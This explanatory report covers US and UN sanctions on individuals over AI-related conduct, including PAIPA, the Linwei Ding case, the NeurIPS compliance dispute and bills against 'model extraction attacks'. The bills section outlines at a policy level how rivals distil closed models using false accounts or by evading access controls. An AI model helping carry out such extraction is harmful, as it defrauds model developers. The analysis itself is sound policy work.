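# Sanctions and visa bans on individual engineers, executives and researchers for AI-related violations

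## What does it mean to put a person on a sanctions list?

Sanctions are restrictions that governments and the United Nations use to put pressure on others without force. Some apply to a whole country, while targeted sanctions apply to particular people and organisations, whom the government names on a public list. Formally naming someone this way is called a listing, or designation. It is not a criminal conviction, and no court hears the case first. The person usually learns of the decision when the public does.

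A listing can bring several restrictions that are easily confused. An asset freeze stops others from dealing with the person's property. A visa ban keeps the person out of one country, while a UN travel ban obliges every member state to refuse entry or transit. An entry on the US Entity List cuts the person off from controlled American goods and technology. An AI engineer, a chip broker and the head of an AI company could each face any of these restrictions, with very different results.

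### Why governments list people as well as companies

The owners of a listed company can easily replace it by registering a new one under another name, transferring the contracts and working from the same office. To deal with a similar problem, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which maintains the Entity List, can list a street address when several listed firms share it or when officials do not know the name of the firm operating there. People are harder to replace because engineers keep their training and experience when they change employers, and a good buyer keeps their supplier contacts.

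Listing an owner also helps when a company changes its name. Under the Treasury's "50 Percent Rule", a freeze on listed people extends to any entity in which they together own half or more, even if the entity itself isn't listed. The Commerce Department wrote a similar rule for the Entity List in September 2025 but soon suspended it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027.

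Governments list people in large numbers. Security Council Report's *DPRK Sanctions Fact Sheet* counts 80 individuals and 75 entities on the UN's North Korea list. The first entry in a March 2020 copy of the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 744* (2020), is a man in Afghanistan. The UN's North Korea measures also control skills themselves. According to the UN Security Council committee that oversees the measures, member states must prevent specialised teaching of North Koreans in subjects that could help the country's nuclear and missile programmes, such as advanced materials science and electrical engineering.

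### The asset freeze

Most American asset freezes rest on the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The President declares an emergency over a foreign threat and issues an executive order setting the criteria for listing. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then applies those criteria to individuals. The legal scholar Elena Chachko describes the steps in *Due Process Is in the Details* (2019). OFAC gathers information from US agencies, foreign governments, UN experts and public sources, and sets out the evidence in a memorandum. Other departments review the proposal, and lawyers check that it is legally sufficient. OFAC then normally publishes a short statement of reasons and adds the name to its main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List).

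The standard of proof is low. The National Law Review's *DC Circuit Affirms OFAC's Broad Discretion to Deny De-Listing Requests* reports that OFAC describes its burden as a "reason to believe", but that the agency worries about lawsuits and usually gathers far more evidence than this requires. Courts also defer to OFAC. In March 2020 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, called its own standard of review "highly deferential" and ruled against Ayman Joumaa, whom OFAC had listed in 2011 for laundering drug money. Judges can also read classified evidence that the listed person never sees.

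The effects are immediate. According to OFAC (2002), guidance that has since been updated, a freeze (or "blocking") covers all the listed person's property in the United States or in the possession or control of a US person, including bank accounts, shares, land and houses. The owner keeps title but cannot sell, withdraw or transfer anything without permission. Whoever holds the property must report it to OFAC within ten business days. US persons also may not do any business with the listed person. The term "US person" covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone inside the United States, and American companies, including their foreign branches.

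The freeze does not confiscate anything, and it does not directly affect a salary that a Chinese university pays in yuan into a Chinese bank.

A listing has no fixed end date. The person can ask OFAC to reconsider by arguing that the basis for the listing was insufficient or that the circumstances behind it "no longer apply", as the court put it in *Fulmen Company et al v. OFAC* (2020), a case about weapons proliferation sanctions. The person can also propose remedial steps, such as leaving a post. According to the National Law Review, proving that OFAC got its facts wrong is the least promising approach. Chachko cites OFAC's claim that it removes hundreds of names a year, but she also records complaints of long delays while the assets stay frozen. Joumaa asked for reconsideration in 2016 and was still in court four years later.

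Foreigners have fewer legal grounds than Americans for challenging sanctions in US courts. Several constitutional challenges have succeeded, but they came from organisations with ties to the United States. A foreign engineer without such ties can argue only that OFAC broke the statute or acted arbitrarily. Chachko gives the example of Yassin Kadi, an alleged financier of terrorism. He won twice at the European Union's highest court, but an American court dismissed his case.

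### The visa ban

A US asset freeze does not bar anyone from entering the United States. IEEPA is an economic law, and the Immigration and Nationality Act governs entry, so the government needs a separate order under that act to keep someone out. A general order has existed since July 2011, when President Barack Obama (2011) issued *Proclamation 8693*. It suspends the entry of foreigners who meet the criteria of certain UN travel bans or certain IEEPA sanctions orders, which are listed in two annexes. Newer sanctions orders usually contain their own entry clause. Because of the proclamation and these clauses, a freeze and an entry ban often come together.

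Under the proclamation, the Secretary of State identifies the people it covers "in his or her sole discretion" and sets the standards for doing so. There is effectively no burden of proof, and the text gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. The Secretary can waive the ban for a person whose visit would not harm US interests. Removal from the SDN List ends the usual reason for the ban, but it does not oblige anyone to issue a visa.

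The State Department can also refuse entry to a named person without freezing their assets. NAFSA's *Statutory Bases for Travel Bans and Restrictions*, a guide from an association of international educators, cites a section of immigration law that lets the Secretary of State exclude an individual on "reasonable ground to believe" that the visit could have serious adverse consequences for foreign policy. A broader section lets the President suspend the entry of "any class of aliens" whose arrival would be detrimental to US interests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded "Travel Ban" to Take Effect January 1, 2026* (2025). This kind of ban doesn't have to name individuals. One example is the US ban on certain Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian and military sectors.

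Congress sometimes puts an asset freeze and a visa ban in the same law. The *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), or PAIPA, which deals with the theft of trade secrets, sets them out in separate paragraphs. The visa paragraph also immediately cancels any visa the person already holds.

A visa ban keeps a person out of only the country that imposes it, unless other countries impose bans of their own, as Britain can under its 2018 sanctions act.

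### The UN travel ban

A UN travel ban is much wider. When the Security Council sets up a sanctions programme, it usually creates a committee of all 15 Council members to run it. The committee adds names by consensus, so any one member can stop a listing. It decides whether the person meets the criteria in the Council's resolution. No court tests the evidence beforehand, so in effect the evidence is sufficient if it persuades the 15 governments, including the five permanent members.

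Once a person is under a UN travel ban, every member state must keep them out, even for a change of planes. The exception is their home country. The UN Security Council's *Travel ban* page on its earlier Iran programme notes that a state need not refuse entry to its own nationals. The same listing normally carries an asset freeze that all member states must apply, so it covers bank accounts in Dubai or Zurich as well as New York. In the North Korean programme, the travel ban also covers people who act on behalf of a listed person, and each state decides for itself who they are.

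These bans can end and later resume. Reuters journalist Michelle Nichols (2025) reported in *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* that UN measures on Iranian individuals returned to force on September 28, 2025.

Getting off a UN list is slow. People on the Council's main terrorism list can take their case to an independent Ombudsperson. Everyone else, including anyone listed over weapons or technology, has to go through an official called the Focal Point, according to the Swiss government's *Enhancing Legitimacy UN Security Council Sanctions by Strengthening Fair and Clear Procedures* (2025). The UN Security Council (2024) strengthened that office in resolution 2744. The Focal Point now spends up to four months collecting information from governments and two months in dialogue with the petitioner, and can extend each stage by two months. The committee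 then has two months to act on the Focal Point's report, which is not allowed to contain a recommendation. If no committee member and no state concerned supports removal in that time, the request fails automatically. If one does, the committee votes under its normal procedure, so a single objection keeps the name on the list.

Chachko recounts a case in which Belgium proposed a Belgian couple for a UN sanctions list and then applied the sanctions to them. Belgium later dropped its criminal proceedings against the couple and asked the Security Council to remove them from the list. The UN Human Rights Committee found that Belgium had violated their freedom of movement and their right to reputation.

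### The Entity List

The Entity List is an export control list that, despite its name, includes individuals. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on it. The standard in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that someone has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

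From the day after the listing, nobody may send the person the items named in the entry without a licence from the Commerce Department. This binds foreign sellers too, because the rule also covers re-exports. Almost none of the usual licensing exceptions apply. The listing does not affect the person's bank account or visa.

Removing a name from the list is harder than adding one, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* (2024) requires a majority vote of the committee to add a name but a unanimous vote to remove it. A department that loses a vote can appeal through two higher boards to the President. A listed person can request removal in writing, and the decision is final within the export control system.

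### Banks, employers and conferences

Much of the damage from a listing comes from people and businesses that the law does not directly order to do anything. A bank in Singapore, for example, is not a US person, but OFAC prohibits foreigners from causing US persons to break sanctions. The bank would do that if it sent a listed customer's dollars through its correspondent bank in New York. It might also face sanctions for helping a listed person. Closing the account is the easiest way to avoid both risks. Chachko writes that listings restrict "even basic financial transactions", though she gives no count of closed accounts.

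A listing can also affect people with similar names. OFAC does not issue certificates showing that somebody is not on its lists, so a researcher who shares a name with a listed person has no official document to show the bank. The restrictions also apply to small transactions. If a listed person has an interest in a parcel, an American shipping company must hold it and may not return it to the sender.

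Employing a listed engineer does not put a company under a freeze, since the 50 Percent Rule depends on ownership. But the company's American staff, investors and suppliers must avoid any transaction with that engineer. A firm that sells only at home may not care, but one that wants American cloud computing or a New York share listing has a good reason to let the engineer go, or not to hire them.

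Publishing matters more to researchers, and US law contains a protection for it. IEEPA does not allow the President to regulate, even indirectly, personal communication that transfers nothing of value or the import and export of "information or informational materials". An American scientist can therefore read a listed colleague's paper and write back with comments. Many programmes also exempt travel.

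The protection has limits. For example, the rules of the Congo sanctions programme, reproduced by FindLaw, do not exempt work that is "not yet created and completed", services that help to create it, or exports of software that falls under export controls. The U.S. Treasury's *Exempt transactions* rule for the Darfur programme withdraws the exemptions from people whose property the US has frozen under its UN obligations, meaning those on both the SDN List and the UN list.

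In 2026, a serious dispute arose at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, over whether peer review counts as exchanging information or as a service that helps create it. On March 23, the US foundation that runs the conference published a handbook that excluded submissions from sanctioned institutions and linked to an OFAC search tool. Besides the SDN List, the tool includes people and companies under lighter restrictions. The rule as first written covered the Chinese technology companies Huawei and SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

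Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior researchers quickly resigned in response, and that the China Computer Federation called for disengaging from the conference unless the rule changed. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review papers. On March 27 China's largest federation of science and technology professionals announced a boycott, and the organisers apologised the same day. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said that the link had covered far more than the law required.

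The corrected rule is narrower. According to its *Institutional Eligibility* page, NeurIPS considers peer review, editing and publishing to be services that US law forbids it to provide to anyone on the SDN List. It turns away listed people and institutions, and any individual it reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. Institutions on OFAC's less restrictive lists can submit.

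The law may not require even this much. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that in 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. The reversal allowed the journals of a large American engineering society to continue reviewing and copyediting work from Iran, Cuba and elsewhere. But the 2004 decision concerned authors who lived in embargoed countries, while NeurIPS is dealing with authors whom OFAC has listed or whose employers it has listed. An organisation that wants to limit its legal costs will tend to interpret the rules cautiously. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, suggested that NeurIPS should at least tell people whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

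The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that in April, despite the apology, the Chinese federation was still refusing to count papers at NeurIPS 2026 as academic achievements. Chinese researchers with no connection to any listed body therefore also lost academic credit, because of the federation's response.

### One listing, three people

Suppose OFAC puts three foreigners on the SDN List and the State Department bars them from entering the United States. One is a broker who buys chips and takes payment in dollars. Another is an AI executive with a house abroad. The third is a laboratory researcher who owns nothing outside their country but travels to conferences. The table also shows what a UN travel ban or Entity List entry would add.

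| Measure | Broker | Executive | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| US asset freeze | Stops dollar payments | Freezes the house if it is in the US | Freezes nothing, but ends services from US organisations |
| US visa ban | Small effect if suppliers are elsewhere | Ends visits to a US house | Closes conferences and posts in the US |
| UN travel ban, if added | Ends buying trips | Ends visits to a house in any foreign country | Closes every conference abroad |
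| Entity List entry, if added | Cuts off the US goods being traded | Small effect | Small effect, unless the researcher orders equipment in person |

The freeze affects the broker most. A dollar transfer between two foreign banks usually passes through a bank in the United States, which must stop the money and hold it. The broker's obvious response is to take payment in another currency, or to put a company in a cousin's name so that the 50 Percent Rule does not apply.

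The effect on the executive's house depends on where it is. If it is in California, the executive still owns it but cannot sell it or rent it out, and cannot enter the country to live there. If it is in London, the American freeze does not cover it unless a US person holds it on the executive's behalf, and the executive can keep using it until Britain imposes sanctions too. A large shareholding could matter more than the house, because if the executive owns half of an AI company, the freeze applies to the whole company.

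The researcher has the least property to lose, but sanctions can also shut them out of conferences. NeurIPS 2026 has its main site in Sydney and satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris. A US visa ban rules out only Atlanta. The ban on dealings that comes with an asset freeze rules out Sydney and Paris as well, because the foundation behind the conference is American and will not review the researcher's paper. A conference run by a European society might still accept the paper, and the researcher could fly there to present it unless they were also under a UN travel ban.

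### Conduct and status

Restrictions can be conduct-based, responding to what a person has done, or status-based, responding to what a person belongs to or once belonged to, such as a university, an employer or a nationality. Listing a broker for smuggling chips would be conduct-based. The military-civil fusion visa ban is status-based, as is the US rule of October 2022 that requires Americans to have a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China.

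Laws often mix conduct and status. PAIPA covers foreigners who knowingly took part in or benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets, a test based on conduct, although "knowingly" includes cases where the person should have known. It also covers the chief executive and every board member of a company that did so, a test based on status. The President must report to Congress on whether those individuals had any part in the theft, but the sanctions apply either way.

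Other criteria fall in between. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quotes a 2023 Treasury determination, made under the main executive order on Russia, that exposes to sanctions anyone found to "operate or have operated" in a particular sector. Working in an industry is something a person does, but for most people in that industry it is simply their job.

The difference affects what a person can do about the restriction. Someone who fears a conduct-based listing can avoid the conduct, and someone already listed can stop and then ask for removal on the ground that circumstances have changed. People can sometimes escape a status-based measure by resigning from a board or leaving an employer, but not if it depends on where they studied ten years ago.

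## Which AI-related acts can already get a person listed?

Stealing trade secrets from an American AI company is the clearest AI-related ground on which the United States can list a person. PAIPA, the 2022 act on trade secret theft, covers the thief, the people who finance the theft, and the people who run a company that profits from it. Two bills introduced in 2026 would also allow listing for copying a closed AI model by collecting its answers. In the reported cases of AI-chip smuggling, individuals have faced prosecution rather than listing.

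### Who PAIPA covers

PAIPA, which became law on January 5, 2023, requires the President to report at least once a year on foreigners involved in the theft of American trade secrets, and to sanction the people and organisations that the report identifies. The theft must be "significant", which the act does not define, and must have happened on or after the day the act became law. It must also be likely to result in, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.

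The President can identify four groups:

- people and organisations that knowingly took part in the theft or benefited from it;
- people and organisations that gave the theft significant financial, material or technological support, or supplied goods or services for it;
- organisations that a thief, beneficiary or supporter owns or controls, or that act on their behalf;
- chief executives and board members of a foreign organisation that took part in the theft, benefited from it or supported it.

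Under the act, "knowingly" covers what a person should have known as well as what they knew. For example, a laboratory director in another country might hire an engineer from an American rival, and the engineer might bring a finished chip design. The director could have benefited "knowingly" even without ever asking where the design came from.

The word "knowingly" appears only in the clause on thieves and beneficiaries, so on a literal reading the President could list a supporter, such as an investor, who believed the thief was honest. Chief executives and board members can be listed for their position alone if their company stole, benefited or gave support, but not if the President identified the company only because of who owns it.

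Once the President has identified a person or company, the consequences are stricter for a person than for a company. For a company, the President chooses at least five of twelve measures, which include an asset freeze, an Entity List entry and a ban on American investment. Another of the twelve refuses visas to the company's officers and controlling shareholders, and another extends sanctions to its top executives.

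The sanctions on an individual are fixed. The President must freeze the person's property, and the person becomes ineligible for a visa, admission to the United States and any other immigration benefit.

The President can waive the sanctions if doing so is in the national interest, but must tell Congress within 15 days and give reasons. The sanctions also do not apply to authorised law enforcement or intelligence activities, to imports of goods, or to travel that the United States must allow as host of the United Nations. The act contains no procedure for a listed person to seek removal. It expires on January 5, 2030, seven years after enactment. A listing under PAIPA alone would presumably lose its legal basis then, although the government could list the person again under another law.

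The act applies only to people who are not US persons, so a Chinese engineer who steals files while working in California is not covered as long as he or she stays in the United States.

### The first use, against traders in cyber tools

The government did not use PAIPA for three years, and the first case, on February 24, 2026, did not involve AI. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) lists three targets: Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian national; his company Matrix LLC, which trades as Operation Zero; and Special Technology Services, an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates.

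Operation Zero deals in exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws. Pitas and Psaledakis (2026), in *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities*, report that Peter Williams, an executive at the American defence contractor L3Harris, took at least eight exploit components from his job and sold them to a Russian buyer for $1.3 million. The exploits were reportedly meant only for the US government and certain allies, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. Williams, an Australian, pleaded guilty to two counts of trade secret theft in 2025, and a court in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison on the day of the sanctions.

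At the same time, the Treasury listed four people and three companies under an older authority, Executive Order 13694, which covers serious malicious activity through computers. Zelenyuk and his companies were among them, so they are listed under both authorities. Foley & Lardner add that the Treasury also listed Zelenyuk's assistant and a second exploit broker, as well as a person with suspected links to the Trickbot cybercrime group. The assistant's listing shows that sanctions can reach employees as well as owners.

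The executive order already covers stealing trade secrets through a computer intrusion, or using the stolen secrets for commercial advantage, so the government would not need PAIPA to list a foreign hacker who broke into an AI company and copied its model. PAIPA also covers cases that involve no hacking. Foley & Lardner gives the examples of an employee who brings a former employer's files to a new job, a joint-venture partner who passes on technical information, and a supplier who uses stolen methods in production. The firm also predicted that the government would use the act aggressively in sectors such as AI and semiconductors, and eight months later the State Department used it in an AI case.

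### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, is a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, prosecutors proved at trial that Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023.

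The files described how Google builds and runs the supercomputers that train its large AI models. They covered the AI chips Google designs, called Tensor Processing Units, and its systems based on graphics processors. They also covered the software that coordinates thousands of chips as one machine and a custom network card that lets those chips exchange data quickly.

While still employed by Google, Ding worked on two ventures in China. Around June 2022 he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own AI company and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai, one of China's programs for attracting skilled people. That December, less than two weeks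 before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

Ding made little effort to hide what he was selling. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, told The Wire China that other cases had similar features but were not done "quite as blatantly". Google alerted the FBI, and on January 6, 2024, at least 18 officers broke down Ding's front door, handcuffed him and took his passport. Prosecutors charged him that March with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is trade secret theft intended or known to benefit a foreign government.

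The trial took 11 days. On January 29, 2026, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison, and each theft count up to 10.

Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's convictions on the seven espionage counts and upheld those on the seven theft counts. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, although prosecutors had pointed to the talent plan application and to evidence that Ding hoped to work with two state-controlled bodies. According to MLex's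 *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge wrote that nothing at trial had linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government or suggested that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it.

Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that on September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage verdict, and Ding is appealing his conviction for theft. The government's appeal may be difficult. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the legal standard is demanding, because it concerns whether any reasonable jury could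 have convicted on the evidence.

### The sanctions on Ding's start-up and its backers

On October 19, 2026, seven weeks after the sentencing, the State Department used PAIPA against five Chinese organisations connected to Ding. It could do so despite the loss of the espionage counts because the act does not require a thief to have intended to help a foreign government. The theft must be significant and must threaten American security or the American economy, and the President, not a jury, decides whether it meets both conditions.

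IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) gives the State Department's ground for each listing. The department says that Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding founded in 2023, knowingly took part in the theft or benefited from it. It says that MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator that operates through a company called Qiji Chuangtan, provided financial or other support. The other three are linked to MiraclePlus by ownership or control. Two are venture capital funds it manages, and one of those funds owns the third.

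PAIPA does not apply to thefts before January 5, 2023, and Ding had been copying files since May 2022. This explains why the department places the theft "on or after January 5, 2023", as quoted in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The act covers the copying in early 2023 and the download that December, but not most of the earlier copying.

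The listing of MiraclePlus should worry investors. It had given Ding's company seed money in return for a stake, as incubators normally do. Ding's application to its programme had advertised his experience with Google's internal systems, so the government could argue that MiraclePlus should have known. But the clause on supporters does not require knowledge, so the government may not have needed that argument. The same clause applies to individuals, so a foreigner who put personal savings into a company like Zhisuan could face an asset freeze and a visa ban if the President judged the support significant.

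The Office of Foreign Assets Control's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the measures against the two funds and the organisation that one of them owns. All three are on the Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List, which is separate from the Treasury's SDN List. They still face a freeze on all their property within American jurisdiction and a ban on all transactions with them, except for imports of goods. Four other measures restrict large loans, foreign exchange, bank transfers and American investment, which brings the total to five, the minimum that PAIPA requires. None of the three entries includes the optional measures that exclude corporate officers or sanction top executives.

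These measures can affect people whom the government has not named. A Chinese engineer with a US green card is a US person even while living in Beijing, so he or she may no longer accept seed money from either fund. The Treasury issued a general licence for winding down transactions with some of the blocked organisations.

### Why the October action named no individuals

Press accounts of the October announcement name five organisations but no people, and give no reason for the omission. At first sight, Ding is the clearest candidate for the list, since a jury had convicted him of the theft itself.

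The most likely explanation is the act's definition of a foreign person, although this is an inference from the text and the State Department has not confirmed it in those accounts. PAIPA treats "any person in the United States" as a US person, and the President can identify only foreign persons. Ding was almost certainly still in the United States in October, because he had been sentenced to prison in San Francisco on September 1 and the FBI had taken his passport in 2024. If this reading is right, the President could list him if he left the country after his sentence, unless he is also a permanent resident.

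This does not explain why the announcement left out the people who run MiraclePlus, which the State Department placed in the group of supporters. The act covers the chief executive and board members of any foreign organisation in that group. Some of MiraclePlus's leaders might be American citizens or permanent residents, whom the act excludes. The President might have issued waivers, which would have required notices to Congress. Or the government may have chosen not to identify them.

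PAIPA requires sanctions on every person the President identifies, but the government can avoid that duty by naming only the company. In February it named an owner, Zelenyuk, along with his businesses. In October it named no individuals. If that omission was deliberate, personal sanctions under the act are less automatic than they look. Two cases are too few to show a policy, but an AI executive cannot assume from the act's wording that a listing of the company will bring a personal listing.

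### Bills against copying a model through its answers

Ding took documents, but a rival can also learn from a closed AI model without obtaining any of the company's files. The rival sends the model large numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers, using a general technique called distillation. It is less clear that PAIPA covers this, because the act requires the theft of a trade secret, and any customer can get the model's answers. That may be one reason members of Congress wrote separate bills.

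Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on April 15, 2026, and the House referred it to its Foreign Affairs Committee. In June, Huizenga offered it again as an addition to a larger bill, through the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues from both parties introduced the Senate version, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act).

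The two bills define a "model extraction attack" in almost the same way, as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The extraction must also get around access controls or geographic restrictions, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms of service that forbid using the model's answers for training. Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of the questions, the coordinated use of many accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule.

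Both bills require the government to assess, within 180 days of their becoming law, who has carried out such attacks. They also cover foreign sellers who knowingly supply accounts to users an AI company has excluded because of their location. The bills do not cover someone merely for providing tools that help people in those countries access the internet for free expression.

The government would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", which under H.R. 8283 would display information about "specific individuals" as well as organisations. The State Department would maintain the list under the April text, and the Commerce Department under the June amendment. Names could stay on it for up to five years. The BLADE Act would have Commerce publish a list of "persons of concern", who could be individuals or entities.

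The bills differ most in whether the President must act against the people identified. H.R. 8283 allows the President to freeze the property of anyone the assessment identifies but does not require it. A person could therefore appear on the public list without facing any legal restriction, although a bank or a foreign employer might still avoid them. The BLADE Act requires the President to freeze the property of every person identified. The only exception is a waiver, and the President must certify to Congress that it is in the national interest before granting it.

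Under H.R. 8283, the committee responsible for the Entity List would vote on each addition, while the BLADE Act would make the addition compulsory. The BLADE Act's requirement applies to an "entity", which in that bill seems to mean an organisation, not an individual.

| | PAIPA | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Law since January 2023, expires January 2030 | Introduced in the House in April 2026, offered as an amendment in June | Introduced in the Senate in 2026 |
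| Conduct | Significant theft of trade secrets | Model extraction attacks and supplying accounts for them | Model extraction attacks and supplying accounts for them |
| Freeze on an identified individual | Required, unless waived | Allowed | Required, unless waived |
| Visa ban on an identified individual | Required, unless waived | None | None |

Neither bill, as introduced, bars anyone from entering the United States, though the State Department could still refuse a visa under its general foreign policy powers. H.R. 8283 includes an exception for admitting foreigners when the United Nations headquarters agreement requires it, but the exception has no effect because the bill contains no entry ban. The drafters may have copied the clause from another sanctions law.

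The BLADE Act defines an attack broadly enough to cover people its sponsors probably do not have in mind. Suppose a doctoral student in Shanghai buys access to an American model from a reseller, collects ten thousand answers and uses them to train a small model for a thesis. If the American company's terms forbid this, the student has carried out a model extraction attack under the Act, which sets no minimum size despite having "large-scale" in its title. If the Commerce Department identified the student, the President would have to impose a freeze or justify a waiver to Congress. Officials would presumably focus on larger targets, but the text does not require them to.

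The same student could not be listed under the BLADE Act while working in Boston, because the Act uses PAIPA's definition of a US person and so excludes anyone located in the United States.

A person who believed the government had listed them by mistake would also have difficulty proving it. Much of the evidence would come from AI companies, which would share it confidentially with the Commerce Department. The government could not publish a company's confidential information without the company's permission. An engineer might therefore be publicly listed because of a competitor's usage records, without being able to see those records. Neither bill sets out a procedure for contesting an entry.

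### Punishing fraud instead of distillation

The Trump administration threatened sanctions over model copying after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. On July 21, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft", according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). Bessent said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while avoiding detection. Fedasiuk's account does not mention any threat against individual engineers.

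Fedasiuk argues that the United States should be ready to sanction industrial-scale fraud but leave distillation alone. AI companies everywhere use distillation, often on their own models. He considers a ban unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Making models impossible to distil would also protect two or three leading American companies and disadvantage every other developer.

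He also thinks Washington overestimates how much Chinese companies owe to the technique. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. He credits Moonshot with developing its own methods for running groups of AI agents. He thinks stopping the attacks would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

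Fedasiuk writes about companies, but his distinction is even more useful for individuals. An engineer who sets up hundreds of accounts under false names knows this is deceptive and can refuse. But one who trains a model on another team's dataset may not know which answers in it came from an American model, or what that model's terms of service allowed. Sanctioning fraud therefore gives people a clear rule to follow, but sanctions for distillation could punish ordinary work.

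The two bills only partly follow this line. False credentials and evasion of access controls both fit Fedasiuk's idea of fraud. A breach of the terms of service need not involve deception, yet under either bill it is enough by itself. Congress could narrow the bills by removing that condition or applying it only to companies. Many Chinese users would still be exposed, because anyone in China who uses a model that an American company blocks there has probably evaded a geographic restriction.

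### Smuggled chips

The US government can already put individuals on the Entity List, and smuggling AI chips seems an obvious reason to do so because it depends on brokers, many of them outside the United States. However, the reported cases against individuals are prosecutions rather than listings. For example, The Next Web reports that American authorities have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, and that Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation.

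The Entity List contains individuals from many trades, and one of them may be an AI chip broker who attracted no attention. Still, prosecution is the natural choice when a suspect is within reach of a court because, unlike a listing, it can lead to prison. In the trade secret cases, the government likewise prosecuted Williams and Ding in American courts and sanctioned the buyers and backers abroad whom it could not arrest.

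## What happened to the nuclear scientists who were listed?

Governments have listed individual nuclear scientists for twenty years. Most of the listed Iranians whose later jobs are public stayed in state work, and several rose to top positions. Their careers are evidence against the idea that listing people makes them leave. They are much weaker evidence about whether listings discourage others from joining, which US officials said in 2019 was their aim.

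### The UN's Iran list

In December 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, the process that produces reactor fuel and, taken further, material for bombs. The annex to the order, *Resolution 1737 (2006)*, named 12 people, of whom seven worked on the nuclear programme, four on missiles and one on both. They ranged from a vice president of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran to an adviser in charge of making valves for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

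All states had to freeze these people's assets but could release money for food, rent, medicine and lawyers. At first, governments only had to "exercise vigilance" over travel and tell the Security Council's committee when a listed person entered or passed through. According to a paper for Hong Kong's Legislative Council, resolution 1803 of March 2008 introduced an outright entry ban. Resolution 1929 of June 2010 extended the ban to everyone on the list. The Security Council's *Hand-out describing implementation by States of Security Council resolutions* (2010) sets out the exceptions, which include religious travel that the committee approves.

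The Council and its committee added 15 people in March 2007, 13 in March 2008, one in 2010 and two in 2012. Many were generals or heads of arms companies. The 41 people and organisations added in June 2010 included only one scientist, according to the United Nations (2010). But the 2008 additions included people well below the top of the programme. Haleh Bakhtiar, born in 1975, went on the list for involvement in producing magnesium at a concentration of 99.9%. Hamid-Reza Mohajerani was 30 when the Council listed him for helping manage production at a uranium conversion plant.

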